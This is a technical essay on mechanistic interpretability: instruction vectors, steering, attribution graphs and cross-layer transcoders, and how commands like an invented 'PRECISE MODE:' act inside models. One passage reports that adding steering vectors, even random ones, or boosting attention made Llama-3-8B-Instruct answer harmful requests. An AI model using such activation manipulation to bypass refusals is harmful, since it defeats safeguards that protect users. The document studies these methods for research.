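The transfer test is more informative. Bigoulaeva and colleagues gave the model a question preceded only by a filler token, and replaced the filler's residual stream with the instruction vector at one layer or at two. Their main measure was the *reciprocal rank* of the correct answer, which is 1 if the model ranks the answer first, 1/2 if second and 1/10 if tenth. They found that some pairs of layers did more together than the sum of what each did alone:

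f(i and j) ≥ f(i) + f(j)

They call this *superadditivity*. It would matter for anyone who patches one layer at a time, since a layer that has little effect alone could be essential in combination with others.

Their appendix gives the average gains for the best layers and pairs, and the pattern is much less consistent than the inequality suggests. These examples come from the 1-billion-parameter models:

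| Version and task | Layers | First alone | Second alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, can the animal fly? | 4 and 8 | at most 0.05 | at most 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Base, colour of the animal | 6 and 7 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Preference-trained, antonyms | 0 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The first pair of layers gains more than the sum of the two layers' separate gains, the second gains less than the sum, and the third does worse than either layer alone. In the instruction-tuned version, layer 3 alone gains 0.14 on antonyms, and adding layer 14 or 15 doesn't change that.

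Part of the superadditivity might also come from the measure. Suppose the correct answer starts in 100th place and each patch divides its rank by five. One patch moves it to 20th place, a gain of 0.04 in reciprocal rank, and both together move it to 4th, a gain of 0.24. The joint gain is three times the sum of the separate gains, even though each patch has the same effect on rank with or without the other. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also measured logits, which avoid this problem. But in the preference-trained 7-billion-parameter model, on the question of whether an animal can fly, patching layer 0 alone raised the answer's logit by 4.05, patching layer 1 alone raised it by 3.44, and patching both raised it by only 4.41.

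The statistical tests don't settle the matter, because they seem to contain an error. For each sample, Bigoulaeva and colleagues recorded whether the inequality held, which gives a proportion between 0 and 1. Every t-value they report is about −985 or lower, as would happen if the software compared the proportion with 50 instead of 0.5. With 100 samples, half of which satisfy the inequality, t = (0.5 − 50) / 0.0503, or about −985. Such a test would be highly "significant" whatever the data. If this is the error, the inequality held in only 39 of 100 samples for layers 3 and 7 on the flying task in the instruction-tuned 1B model, although that pair is one of their main examples.

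Some layers probably do work together. A graph can include a component that needs two inputs at once, like component C in the earlier example, but scoring components one at a time and adding up the scores fails in such cases. Bigoulaeva and colleagues go too far when they conclude, because layers work together, that graphs of components are unreliable for tracing instructions.

### Do instruction vectors select circuits?

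Bigoulaeva and colleagues also propose that early layers build these instruction vectors with nearly the same heads for every task, and that the vectors then determine which heads process the question in later layers. They call the vectors *circuit selectors*. If this is right, it's the best available support for the idea that a command switches on a circuit.

The evidence comes from tracing paths through the model. For a particular prompt, the method replaces each nonlinear step with a linear map that gives the same result near that input. The model's output is then a sum of contributions, one from each path that runs from an input token through the layers. There are too many paths to compute, so the method follows each head only to the token it attended to most. It keeps a path if that path's contribution by itself ranks the correct answer among the top 100 tokens. It then counts how often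 each head appears in the paths that start at the instruction's last token.

The tasks for comparatives, antonyms and animal colours used similar heads in the early layers but different heads in the later ones. The instruction's last token usually had more high-ranking paths than the other tokens. The exception was "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." The full stop after its first sentence had the most, so the end of a command isn't always the best place to look.

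Bigoulaeva and colleagues ran the path analysis only on 1-billion-parameter models, and in most detail on the two adjective tasks. They repeated it on fewer samples, following each head's two most-attended tokens. In layers 0 and 1, 81 to 91% of the heads that were active in either analysis were active in both, but in layers 14 and 15 only 24 to 48% were. The claim about selection depends on these late heads, and which of them are active therefore changes a lot with the number of tokens followed.

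The analysis keeps a path only if it promotes the correct answer, and the two tasks have different correct answers for the same adjective (for "cold", these are "colder" and "hot"). Because late heads are close to the output, the analysis could pick different ones for the two tasks even if the instruction vector selected nothing.

This part of the study also included no intervention. To test selection directly, an experimenter could give the model the comparative instruction and replace the vector at its last token with the one for antonyms. The late heads should then switch to the antonym pattern, and disabling those heads should hurt antonyms more than comparatives. Until someone does this, the claim that instruction vectors select circuits is a plausible hypothesis about small models.

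### Early summaries and just-in-time vectors

Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe the model as summarising an instruction "eagerly", before it reads the question. Li, Campbell and colleagues found something closer to the opposite in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025). They gave Gemma 3 models lists of questions and answers, then copied the residual stream at various tokens to the same place in a prompt without examples.

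The vector from the last token before the answer restored the task well in 12 of 14 simple cases. For most tasks, vectors from the other punctuation and formatting tokens restored almost nothing. Yet a probe could identify the task almost perfectly from all of these tokens, even when the tasks shared a vocabulary. A probe can therefore decode a task long before the model has a vector that makes another run perform it, so even 98% probe accuracy is weak evidence that a vector can transfer the task.

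The two studies can both be right. Li and colleagues used examples, which, unlike an instruction, have no single point where the task is fully stated. They also used a stricter measure, counting correct answers, while Bigoulaeva and colleagues counted improvements in rank and never found an average gain above 0.17 for a pair of layers on their four paired tasks. The instruction's last token may hold a partial summary that later tokens draw on, with the model assembling a usable vector only when it's about to answer. Li and colleagues also found some early transfer, since moving the vector from the colon before a question to the final position partly restored the task.

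Comparing the accounts properly would require taking vectors from both places in the same instructed prompts and scoring both by accuracy on the same questions without the instruction.

Li and colleagues also found tasks that don't fit into one vector. On two counting tasks, the vector recovered less than half of the accuracy the examples gave, even with 32 examples. When a prompt called for several different tasks in a row, the vector mostly supported only the first, and representations of the later tasks formed at the commas before their answers. A command meant to govern a long reply may likewise have no single representation to extract.

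### Steering shows a means of control

If adding a vector makes a model behave as though it had received an instruction, the vector is sufficient to change the behaviour. This doesn't show that the instruction normally works by adding that vector.

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of controlling Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 15 tasks, including attempts to make it answer harmful requests. On the harmful requests, an instruction to comply never worked, adding the best of five purpose-built vectors worked 66% of the time, and adding a random vector worked 83% of the time. The random vector is not the model's representation of compliance. Adding a large enough vector in any of many directions presumably disrupts whatever produces refusals.

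The earlier warning about searching for the direction with the largest effect applies here too. Liu and Chen ran such a search in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, excluding the main directions in which the activations naturally vary and the best direction from an earlier search. The search still found vectors that changed the verb in a grammar task, and about 30% of these successes depended on later activity outside its usual range. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on such activity.

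Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) make a more general argument in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. They extend the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely give different internal states, and show that a steered state almost surely matches no prompt's state exactly. This holds for steering vectors made by subtracting one average from another. Even when a vector is designed to produce a match at one token, the states almost surely differ from the next token on. Mishra and colleagues therefore warn against treating successful steering as evidence of what prompts can do.

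The warning is sensible, but the theorem gives it only weak support. "Precise mode" and "precise mood" never produce exactly the same state either, but that doesn't show that they work by unrelated mechanisms. The warning depends on whether any prompt can produce a state close enough to have the same effect for the same reason, and the proof leaves that open. Searches in three real models found no close match, though no search can cover all prompts.

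Guardieiro and colleagues' own method, InstABoost, changes attention instead of adding a vector. It keeps the instruction in the prompt and adds a constant B to every head's raw attention score for the instruction's tokens, in every layer. This multiplies those tokens' weight relative to other tokens by e^B. For example, if a head gives the instruction 10% of its attention and e^B is 9, the instruction's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The other tokens' combined weight is also 0.9, so the instruction now gets half the attention. Success rose from 69% to 88% on tasks about expressing an emotion and from 0% to 59% on the harmful requests, but didn't improve on average for question answering.

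These gains show that the instruction's tokens carry information that the model can use more strongly than it normally does. They can't show which heads use it, because the method changes all of them at once. A user who gets better answers by boosting attention to "PRECISE MODE:" therefore learns almost nothing about where the command acts. Guardieiro and colleagues count changing every head as an advantage because nobody has to search for the right ones, and it is an advantage when the goal is to control the model.

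The experimenter could build a function vector for the command, with "ANSWER THE QUESTION:" as the uninformative baseline, and choose the heads using questions that are not in the test. Because each head's average also includes what any instruction would produce, they should subtract the average for the neutral prefix before adding up the heads. Suppose, again with invented figures, that adding the result to prompts with the neutral prefix reduces the errors from 310 to 288, while a vector of the same length built from "CHEERFUL MODE:" gives 307 and a random one gives 311. The vector is then sufficient to produce most of the command's 30-error advantage, and neither a general response to commands nor the vector's length explains the effect.

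To find out whether the command normally relies on those heads, the experimenter still has to reset them while "PRECISE MODE:" is in the prompt, as in the earlier test of H. Even if the errors then stay near 280, the vector may be useful for making the model more accurate.

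## Building an attribution graph for a prompt

Resetting heads or moving a vector to another prompt doesn't show the steps between the command "PRECISE MODE:" and the output "Canberra". With path patching, the experimenter has to guess which connection to test, because even a small model has far too many to test all of them.

An *attribution graph* shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, for one prompt and one output token. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) graph how the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2 completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph includes intermediate features for Texas, which the prompt never mentions. When they suppressed those features and strengthened the ones for California, the most likely answer changed to "Sacramento". Patching can show where information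 about Dallas matters, but researchers have to suspect the Texas step before they can test for it.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in March 2025. They developed it on a small 18-layer model and also applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### The cross-layer transcoder

Neurons tend to be polysemantic, so a graph of them would be hard to read. A *transcoder* is a trained substitute for a model's MLPs, made of sparse features. It takes the same input as an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, using only a few active features at a time. (A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it was given, so it describes what the model represents at one point but not how an MLP transforms it.)

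In a per-layer transcoder, each feature writes only to the output of its own layer. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output y(ℓ) adds up what all features up to that layer write to it:

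ŷ(ℓ) = sum over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of [ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) · a(ℓ′) ]

Training adjusts the encoder matrices W_enc and the decoder matrices W_dec to minimise

loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ · Σ tanh( c · ‖dec‖ · a )

The first sum runs over layers and penalises estimation errors. The second runs over features, and ‖dec‖ is the norm of all of a feature's decoder weights. Because tanh levels off at 1, the second sum roughly counts the active features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

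The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active at a typical token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Haiku, the figures were 30 million features, 235 active and 21.7%.

### The replacement model and its local version

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. Its attention heads work as usual, but each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from earlier layers, so errors build up. With the largest transcoder, the 18-layer replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes very easy continuations. On prompts like these, a graph of the plain replacement model would explain a different answer from the original's about half the time.

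They therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns and the denominators of its normalisation steps, then hold both fixed. They also record how far the transcoder misses at each layer and token position, and add the difference back:

ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y

Every activation and every logit now matches the original exactly. The match holds "only on the given input" (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026), because the corrections are specific to that prompt.

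The exact match is not evidence that the model computes its answer the way the graph shows, because it would hold even for an untrained transcoder. With random weights, ŷ would be useless and the correction y − ŷ would be huge, but by construction their sum would still be y. The graph would decompose the output correctly, but into meaningless features.

Small corrections are more encouraging, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder could reproduce all its training activations perfectly and still have learned a different function from the model's. For example, x + 2, 2x and x² all give 4 when x is 2, and only trying another value of x can distinguish them. Whether the transcoder and the model respond alike to interventions (mechanistic faithfulness) has to be tested separately, with experiments on the original model.

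### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node:

- an embedding node for each token of the prompt
- a feature node for each active feature at each token position
- an error node for each correction, with outgoing edges but no incoming ones
- an output node for each candidate next token

An edge measures the direct effect of a source s on a target t, leaving out effects that pass through other features:

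edge(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

Here a_s is the source's activation. The weight w depends on what the source writes, what the target reads, and how the model carries information from one to the other:

w(s → t) = sum over layers ℓ from s up to t of [ dec_s(ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ → t) · enc_t ]

dec_s(ℓ) is the vector that the source writes at layer ℓ, and enc_t is the vector that the target uses to read the residual stream. J adds up all the routes between them through the residual stream and the attention heads. A route through a head multiplies the vector by the recorded attention weight and the head's W_OV matrix. The graph therefore includes what a head copies but takes as given where it attends.

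With attention and normalisation fixed, everything between two features is linear, so the target's input to JumpReLU, called its *preactivation*, is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Hanna and colleagues explain that one backward pass through the model (the operation that computes gradients in training) gives all the edges into one target, so building the graph takes one pass per target node.

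For a small invented example, suppose feature F1 has an activation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.6 to feature G, while F2 has an activation of 1.5 and a weight of 0.8. An error node adds 0.6. G's preactivation is

2.0 × 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.6 = 3.0

G gets 40% of its input from F1, 40% from F2 and 20% from an error node. The output gets 75% of its input from G and 25% from a second error node. F1 and F2 get all their input from the prompt's tokens.

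### Influence through all paths

F1 has no direct edge to the output in this example, but it affects the output through G. To measure such indirect influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. They put these shares in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A contains the influence along paths of one step, A² along paths of two steps, and so on. The total is

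B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum ends after finitely many terms because the graph has no loops. If the graph has several output nodes, each counts in proportion to its probability.

F1's influence on the output is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30, and F2's is the same. Both get all their input from tokens, so the tokens' influence is 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60. The error nodes account for the remaining 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40.

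Influence has no sign, so the original edges are needed to tell whether a feature promotes or suppresses the answer. If F2's weight were −0.8, it would suppress G, lowering its preactivation to 0.6. The shares would still be 40%, 40% and 20%, so F2's influence would stay at 0.30.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores describe how much of a graph rests on error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them clearly. The *replacement score* is the fraction of influence on the output that can be followed all the way back to the prompt's tokens through features:

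replacement = token influence / (token influence + error influence) = 0.60 / 1.00 = 0.60

The *completeness score* looks at each node's inputs separately. It is the average share that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, weighted by the node's influence on the output:

| Node | Influence | Share of input not from errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| G | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
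| F1 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| F2 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Total | 2.35 | | 1.95 |

Completeness is 1.95 / 2.35, or 0.83. It is higher than the replacement score because it counts the explained part of a path, even if the path ends at an error node.

Neither score measures whether the features correspond to steps in the original model. The replacement score also doesn't track how well the replacement model predicts text. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint report from five organisations with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, describes fine-tuning a set of GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The gap (KL divergence) shrank from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

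### Pruning

A full graph is unreadable, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep only the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the total influence. They then prune the remaining edges in the same way, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. They chose both thresholds by hand to keep important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret, and they call them arbitrary.

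The table shows the effect on a graph for the made-up name "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Anything pruned from the graph counts as error in these scores. In the small example, pruning F2 would lower the replacement score from 0.60 to 0.30 and the completeness score from 0.83 to 0.66. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless you know whether it describes the full or the pruned graph.

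Pruning can hide a command's effect. Most of the influence on "Canberra" probably comes from "capital" and "Australia", which the model needs with or without the command. If features that depend on "PRECISE MODE:" have only 5% of the influence, the default threshold could remove all of them, even though they determine whether the model answers "Canberra" or "Sydney". The experimenter should compare the unpruned graphs with and without the command before pruning.

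### Choosing the transcoder

On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", completed with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer ones, both with 10 million features. Completeness was nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. The difference probably comes mostly from the length of the paths. On another prompt, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer one. If errors supply about a fifth of the input at every step, the share that survives is roughly

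0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40

which is close to the two replacement scores. (This is only a rough check, because the lengths and the scores come from different prompts.)

Shorter paths are easier to read but may be less accurate. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaces this path with layer 1 features that write to many later layers. It also hides a stage in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. If the original model has that stage too, the cross-layer graph scores better partly because it leaves out part of the model's computation.

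The joint report also found that cross-layer transcoders generally did better than per-layer ones in GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, even with equal numbers of parameters, though the gap wasn't dramatic. Cross-layer transcoders are harder to train because each feature needs a separate decoder for every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B takes 210 hours on an H100 (a processor used for AI training), and that training one with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B takes 3,844 hours.

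More features improve the scores, with diminishing returns. Features in larger transcoders also tend to be more specialised, so several may represent what one did in a smaller transcoder. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the release post for a set of transcoders covering the Gemma 3 models, suggests using 16,000 features per layer instead of 262,000 to reduce the computation graphs require. It also recommends the versions with skip connections, which add a linear route around the features, and calls these connections strictly beneficial. In the joint report, however, skip connections reduced the reconstruction error in GPT-2 but usually didn't improve the replacement score, so it would be sensible to build a few graphs with and without them before choosing.

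Some researchers use the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons when they set all weak neuron activations to zero. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the late layers of three Gemma 3 models, a sparse set of neurons matched the MLP's response to small changes in its input better than the transcoder did, by 0.1 to 0.2 on a cosine scale. That comparison used per-layer transcoders, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, but it does mean that a feature isn't automatically a better unit than a neuron.

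### Tracing the effect of an instruction

An attribution graph explains the model's output at a particular token, so the experimenter needs to choose a token at which the command changes the answer. A graph for the opening "The" of a reply would mostly explain why replies begin with "The". In the contrast pair used for patching, the token to choose is the one after "is" ("Canberra" or "Sydney"). If the replies were longer, the experimenter would find the first token at which they differ and give both runs the same text up to that point.

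By default, the circuit-tracer software builds a graph for the ten most likely next tokens, or for fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. With these settings, the weights on "Canberra" and "Sydney" would differ between the two graphs, so a node's influence could change just because the probabilities did. It's better to explain the logit difference between "Canberra" and "Sydney" in both runs, which keeps the quantity the same and makes the results easier to compare with those from patching. Hanna and colleagues built this option into the software.

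An attribution graph can target the score of a linear probe instead of a token, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) does. The score measures how strongly the residual stream points in a concept's direction at a given position. For "PRECISE MODE:", the experimenter could use the direction for doubt about the obvious answer. The graph would then show which features raise the doubt, whether or not the doubt affects the answer.

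The next step is to match the nodes of the two graphs by feature and position, and compare their edges. Suppose that G in the small example promotes less obvious answers, F1 responds to requests for accuracy, and F2 responds to Australian cities. The figures are again invented:

| Input to G | With "PRECISE MODE:" | With "ANSWER THE QUESTION:" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 |
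| F2 | 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 | 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 | 0 |
| Error | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The command raises G's preactivation by 1.1, and F1 accounts for 0.9 of that increase. F2 contributes 1.2 under both instructions, but its share of G's input falls from 63% under the neutral instruction to 40% under the command because the other inputs grow. Someone who compared only the shares might wrongly conclude that the command weakens F2.

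An edge can also change when the source feature's activation doesn't. If F1's activation were 2.0 in both runs but its weight were 0.6 with the command and 0.15 without it, the edges would be the same as in the table. The difference would come from the fixed parts of the two runs, most likely heads that attend more to F1's position when the command is present. The experimenter should therefore record activations and weights separately.

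Comparing the graphs also helps identify features that the command switches off. These are missing from the graph with the command because each graph normally shows only active features. To study why Haiku declines some questions about people, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin", and considered every feature that was active on at least one prompt. The same rule would include features that "PRECISE MODE:" suppresses.

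Hundreds of features will differ slightly between almost any two prompts. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) deals with a similar problem when comparing graphs from before and after an edit to a fact stored in a model. One of its scores measures how far a node's change in influence is from the median change, relative to the typical spread. The experimenter could compare "ANSWER THE QUESTION:" with another neutral instruction, such as "REPLY TO THE QUESTION:", to estimate how large a difference to expect from wording alone. Features that differ as much between those two aren't good candidates for the command's mechanism.

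### Software and available models

Anthropic released the circuit-tracer library for building attribution graphs in May 2025. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took. People can also build graphs without writing code on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features. Visitors had made more than 7,000 graphs there by the time of the joint report. The site started with small models and has since added Gemma 3.

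Using the *circuit-tracer* library requires a set of transcoders for the model being studied. Its PyPI page lists cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. It lists only per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion. With Qwen3, an experimenter could start by graphing /think and /no_think, commands whose origin is known, before trying a made-up command.

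Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics card with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. Longer prompts activate more features, so the software considers at most 7,500 by default. A long system prompt could activate more than that.

If no suitable transcoder exists, *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides software for training one. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with about a million features for Llama-3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression reduced the storage needed for the activations from about 20 terabytes to around 4. The paper also shows a GPT-2 graph for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', with a replacement score of 0.77.

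An experimenter studying a command should check what text the transcoder was trained on. A transcoder trained on few instructions may reconstruct the model's response to them badly, which would leave much of the command's effect in error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues trained the transcoder for Haiku on a mixture of ordinary text and the data used to fine-tune the model.

### Labelling the features

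The software produces numbered features, and someone has to work out what each one responds to. To do this by hand, researchers read text that activates each feature, write a label, and merge similar features into *supernodes*. In a graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different forms. Ameisen and colleagues merged them because only the word's initial D mattered here. They also tried automatic clustering, but no method handled every grouping they needed.

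*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites an estimate that interpreting a graph by hand takes about two hours per prompt. Its alternative is to measure each feature's activity on four or five related prompts and use fixed rules to turn the patterns into labels. For example, a feature that is most active on "is" in the Dallas prompt could be responding to that word or helping to produce the next one. If it is also active on "the" and "as" in other prompts, but always just before "capital", it is probably helping to produce "capital".

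For the Dallas prompt, the method grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. The graph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for a version that people had labelled. But the human version grouped only 21 features, and grouping 20 times as many should raise both scores even if the labels are no better.

In a more informative test of the labels, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for another state and amplified those for Texas to see whether the model would answer "Austin". It did for 40 of 49 states with the automatic Texas labels, 38 with the human ones, and none with random features. The features for the other states always came from the automatic method, so the comparison tests only the Texas labels. Even so, the automatic labels seem about as useful as the human ones on this task.

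Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a language model, GPT-5 mini, instead of rules. It describes each feature from example texts, then sorts the descriptions into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with 585. The method found the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure. It also ignores the graph's edges and each feature's position. *ADAG* (2026) does use such information, grouping neurons by their attributions.

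Cheap labelling lets an experimenter study many of the questions on which "PRECISE MODE:" changes the answer, instead of just one. Labelling 100 contrast pairs would cost about $10 if the graphs are small, compared with around 400 hours by hand. But Patel and colleagues' annotator sees the prompt while it groups features. If the prompt begins with "PRECISE MODE:", the annotator may well call a vague feature "precision" for that reason alone, and a human could make the same mistake. The experimenter should hide the prefix from whoever labels the features, and mix the features from both runs so that the labeller can't tell which run each came from.

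## Reading a graph and seeing what it leaves out

The clearest published link between an instruction word and a set of features may come from Claude 3.5 Haiku naming the opposite of "small". Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese. The model completes the French version, *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, with "grand". "Opposite" is an ordinary word, not an invented command, but it works as an instruction here because replacing it with "synonym" changes what the model should do with "small".

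### The opposite of "small" in three languages

To read a graph, a researcher starts at the output and follows the largest edges back towards the prompt. In most of Lindsey and colleagues' graphs, features near the start respond to particular words, features in the middle respond to more abstract properties, and features near the end promote particular output words. Many features are necessary but uninteresting. In a graph for a sum, for instance, many only respond to text about numbers or make numbers in general more likely, without determining *which* number the model gives.

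In the antonym graphs, Lindsey and colleagues separated the operation (finding an opposite), the operand ("small") and the language. At the word for "small", early features respond to the idea of size. At the last token, features in the middle layers become active just before the model names the opposite of a recent adjective. In French, the instruction comes from "contraire". The tokenizer splits this word into pieces, which the model combines before the abstract antonym features become active. Other features at the last token respond to an opening quotation mark in a particular language, or to a text that began in that language. The operation and the operand together lead to "say large" features that work across languages, and the language features help select the word.

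To test this reading, they replaced one part at a time in the original model:

| Part | Where its features are active | Replacement | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Last token, middle layers | Antonym → synonym | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | The word for "small", early layers | Size → heat | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
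| Language | Last token, first few layers | One language → another | The same answer in the new language |

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, but the model still answered French prompts in French and Chinese prompts in Chinese. This is good evidence that the model represents the operation and the operand separately from the language, since features tied to English should have pushed the answer towards English.

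The test most relevant to commands replaced the operation. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the antonym features and added the features they had found for *A synonym of "small" is "*. The "say large" features became less active, and the model wrote a synonym. Features earlier in the network stayed the same, but this is not further evidence, because a change in one layer can't affect the layers before it.

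Lindsey and colleagues set the replacement synonym features to 6 times their activation in the synonym prompt, and the answer changed at about 4 times that activation in all three languages. At their natural strength, these features don't override the instruction. The word "opposite" is in the prompt, where attention heads can still access it, and part of the antonym signal may lie in features outside the group. The test shows that these features can control the operation, but not how much the operation normally depends on them.

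Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the two groups of features can be understood as function vectors for synonyms and antonyms. The groups have opposite effects, but the vectors their features use to read the residual stream all have positive inner products with each other. "Synonym" therefore isn't "antonym" with its sign reversed, and an experimenter who only subtracted the antonym direction would be running a different test.

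The claim that the three languages share a circuit rests partly on a count. Of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The other 10 had too little influence to survive pruning in at least one language, so comparing only the pruned graphs would underestimate the overlap. But the researchers had already grouped these 27 features as multilingual, so the count is not an estimate of how much of the whole computation the languages share.

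### The missing step from "opposite" to "large"

The antonym features are at the last token and the "small" features are several tokens earlier, so attention heads have to connect them. Lindsey and colleagues found that the crucial step from the antonym features to "large" seems to work by changing where heads attend. They call this step "invisible to our current approach" and a kind of counterexample to the method, and they drew it as a dotted line in the simplified diagrams.

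The step is invisible because the method holds the attention patterns fixed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a "small" feature has an activation of 2.0 and a weight of 1.5 to a "say large" feature through one head. The head gives the word "small" 80% of its attention when the antonym features are active, and 10% when they aren't:

with the antonym features: 2.0 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4

without them: 2.0 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.3

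The antonym features add 2.1 to the input of the "say large" feature, but the graph has no edge for this. It shows only an edge of 2.4 from "small" to "say large". That number is correct, but it makes "small" look like a cause of "large" by itself, when "small" would not lead the model to "large" without the instruction.

Pruning makes this worse because a feature's influence is calculated from its edges. A feature that affects the answer only by redirecting attention has no measured influence, so pruning removes it. The antonym features stayed in the graphs because they also have ordinary edges. An instruction that worked entirely through attention could disappear from the pruned graph even if it determined the answer.

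The problem is more obvious in a multiple-choice question. Asked when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers "B". The original graph shows an edge from features at the letter "B" to the output "B". Kamath and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain anything, because we want to know why the model attended to "B" rather than "A" or "C".

In another example from the same study, the features help little even when a researcher knows where to look. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, generic noun features and "banana" features feed into the next step, and the variation between them doesn't explain the different answers. The important difference is in which attention heads carry the information. What Kamath and colleagues call *concordance heads* attend from "yellow"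 to "banana" because the two fit together, while *discordance heads* attend from "red" to "banana" because they don't.

Kamath and colleagues suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, but only in what these heads used for matching. Attention moved from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. A graph with fixed attention would include the result of this check but not the comparison that produced it.

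### Instructions that add content and instructions that redirect attention

Some instructions can be traced in an attribution graph. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a graph for the system prompt "You are a preschool student. Answer directly." When the user asks for the square root of 27, Haiku replies that it doesn't know and suggests playing with blocks. With no system prompt, or with "preschool" changed to "graduate", it correctly answers 3√3.

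In the graph, features for "preschool student" lead to features for preschool-age children, then to features for role-playing as a child, which strengthen "I don't know". A feature for problems that can't easily be solved also contributes. That feature is active for the graduate student too, so it can't produce the refusal alone. It isn't active for the square root of 25, which the model does answer as a preschooler. Adding it there makes a refusal more likely. Strengthening one of the child features, with no persona in the prompt, made the model give its age as five. Anthropic asks readers to treat these findings as preliminary.

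This instruction introduces new content, the idea of a small child, which later features can use. "PRECISE MODE:" introduces much less. If it improves answers, it may do so mainly by changing which parts of the question the heads attend to, or which of several candidate answers they copy. This is a guess, but the "opposite" example shows that even an instruction with its own recognisable features can have some of its most important effects through attention.

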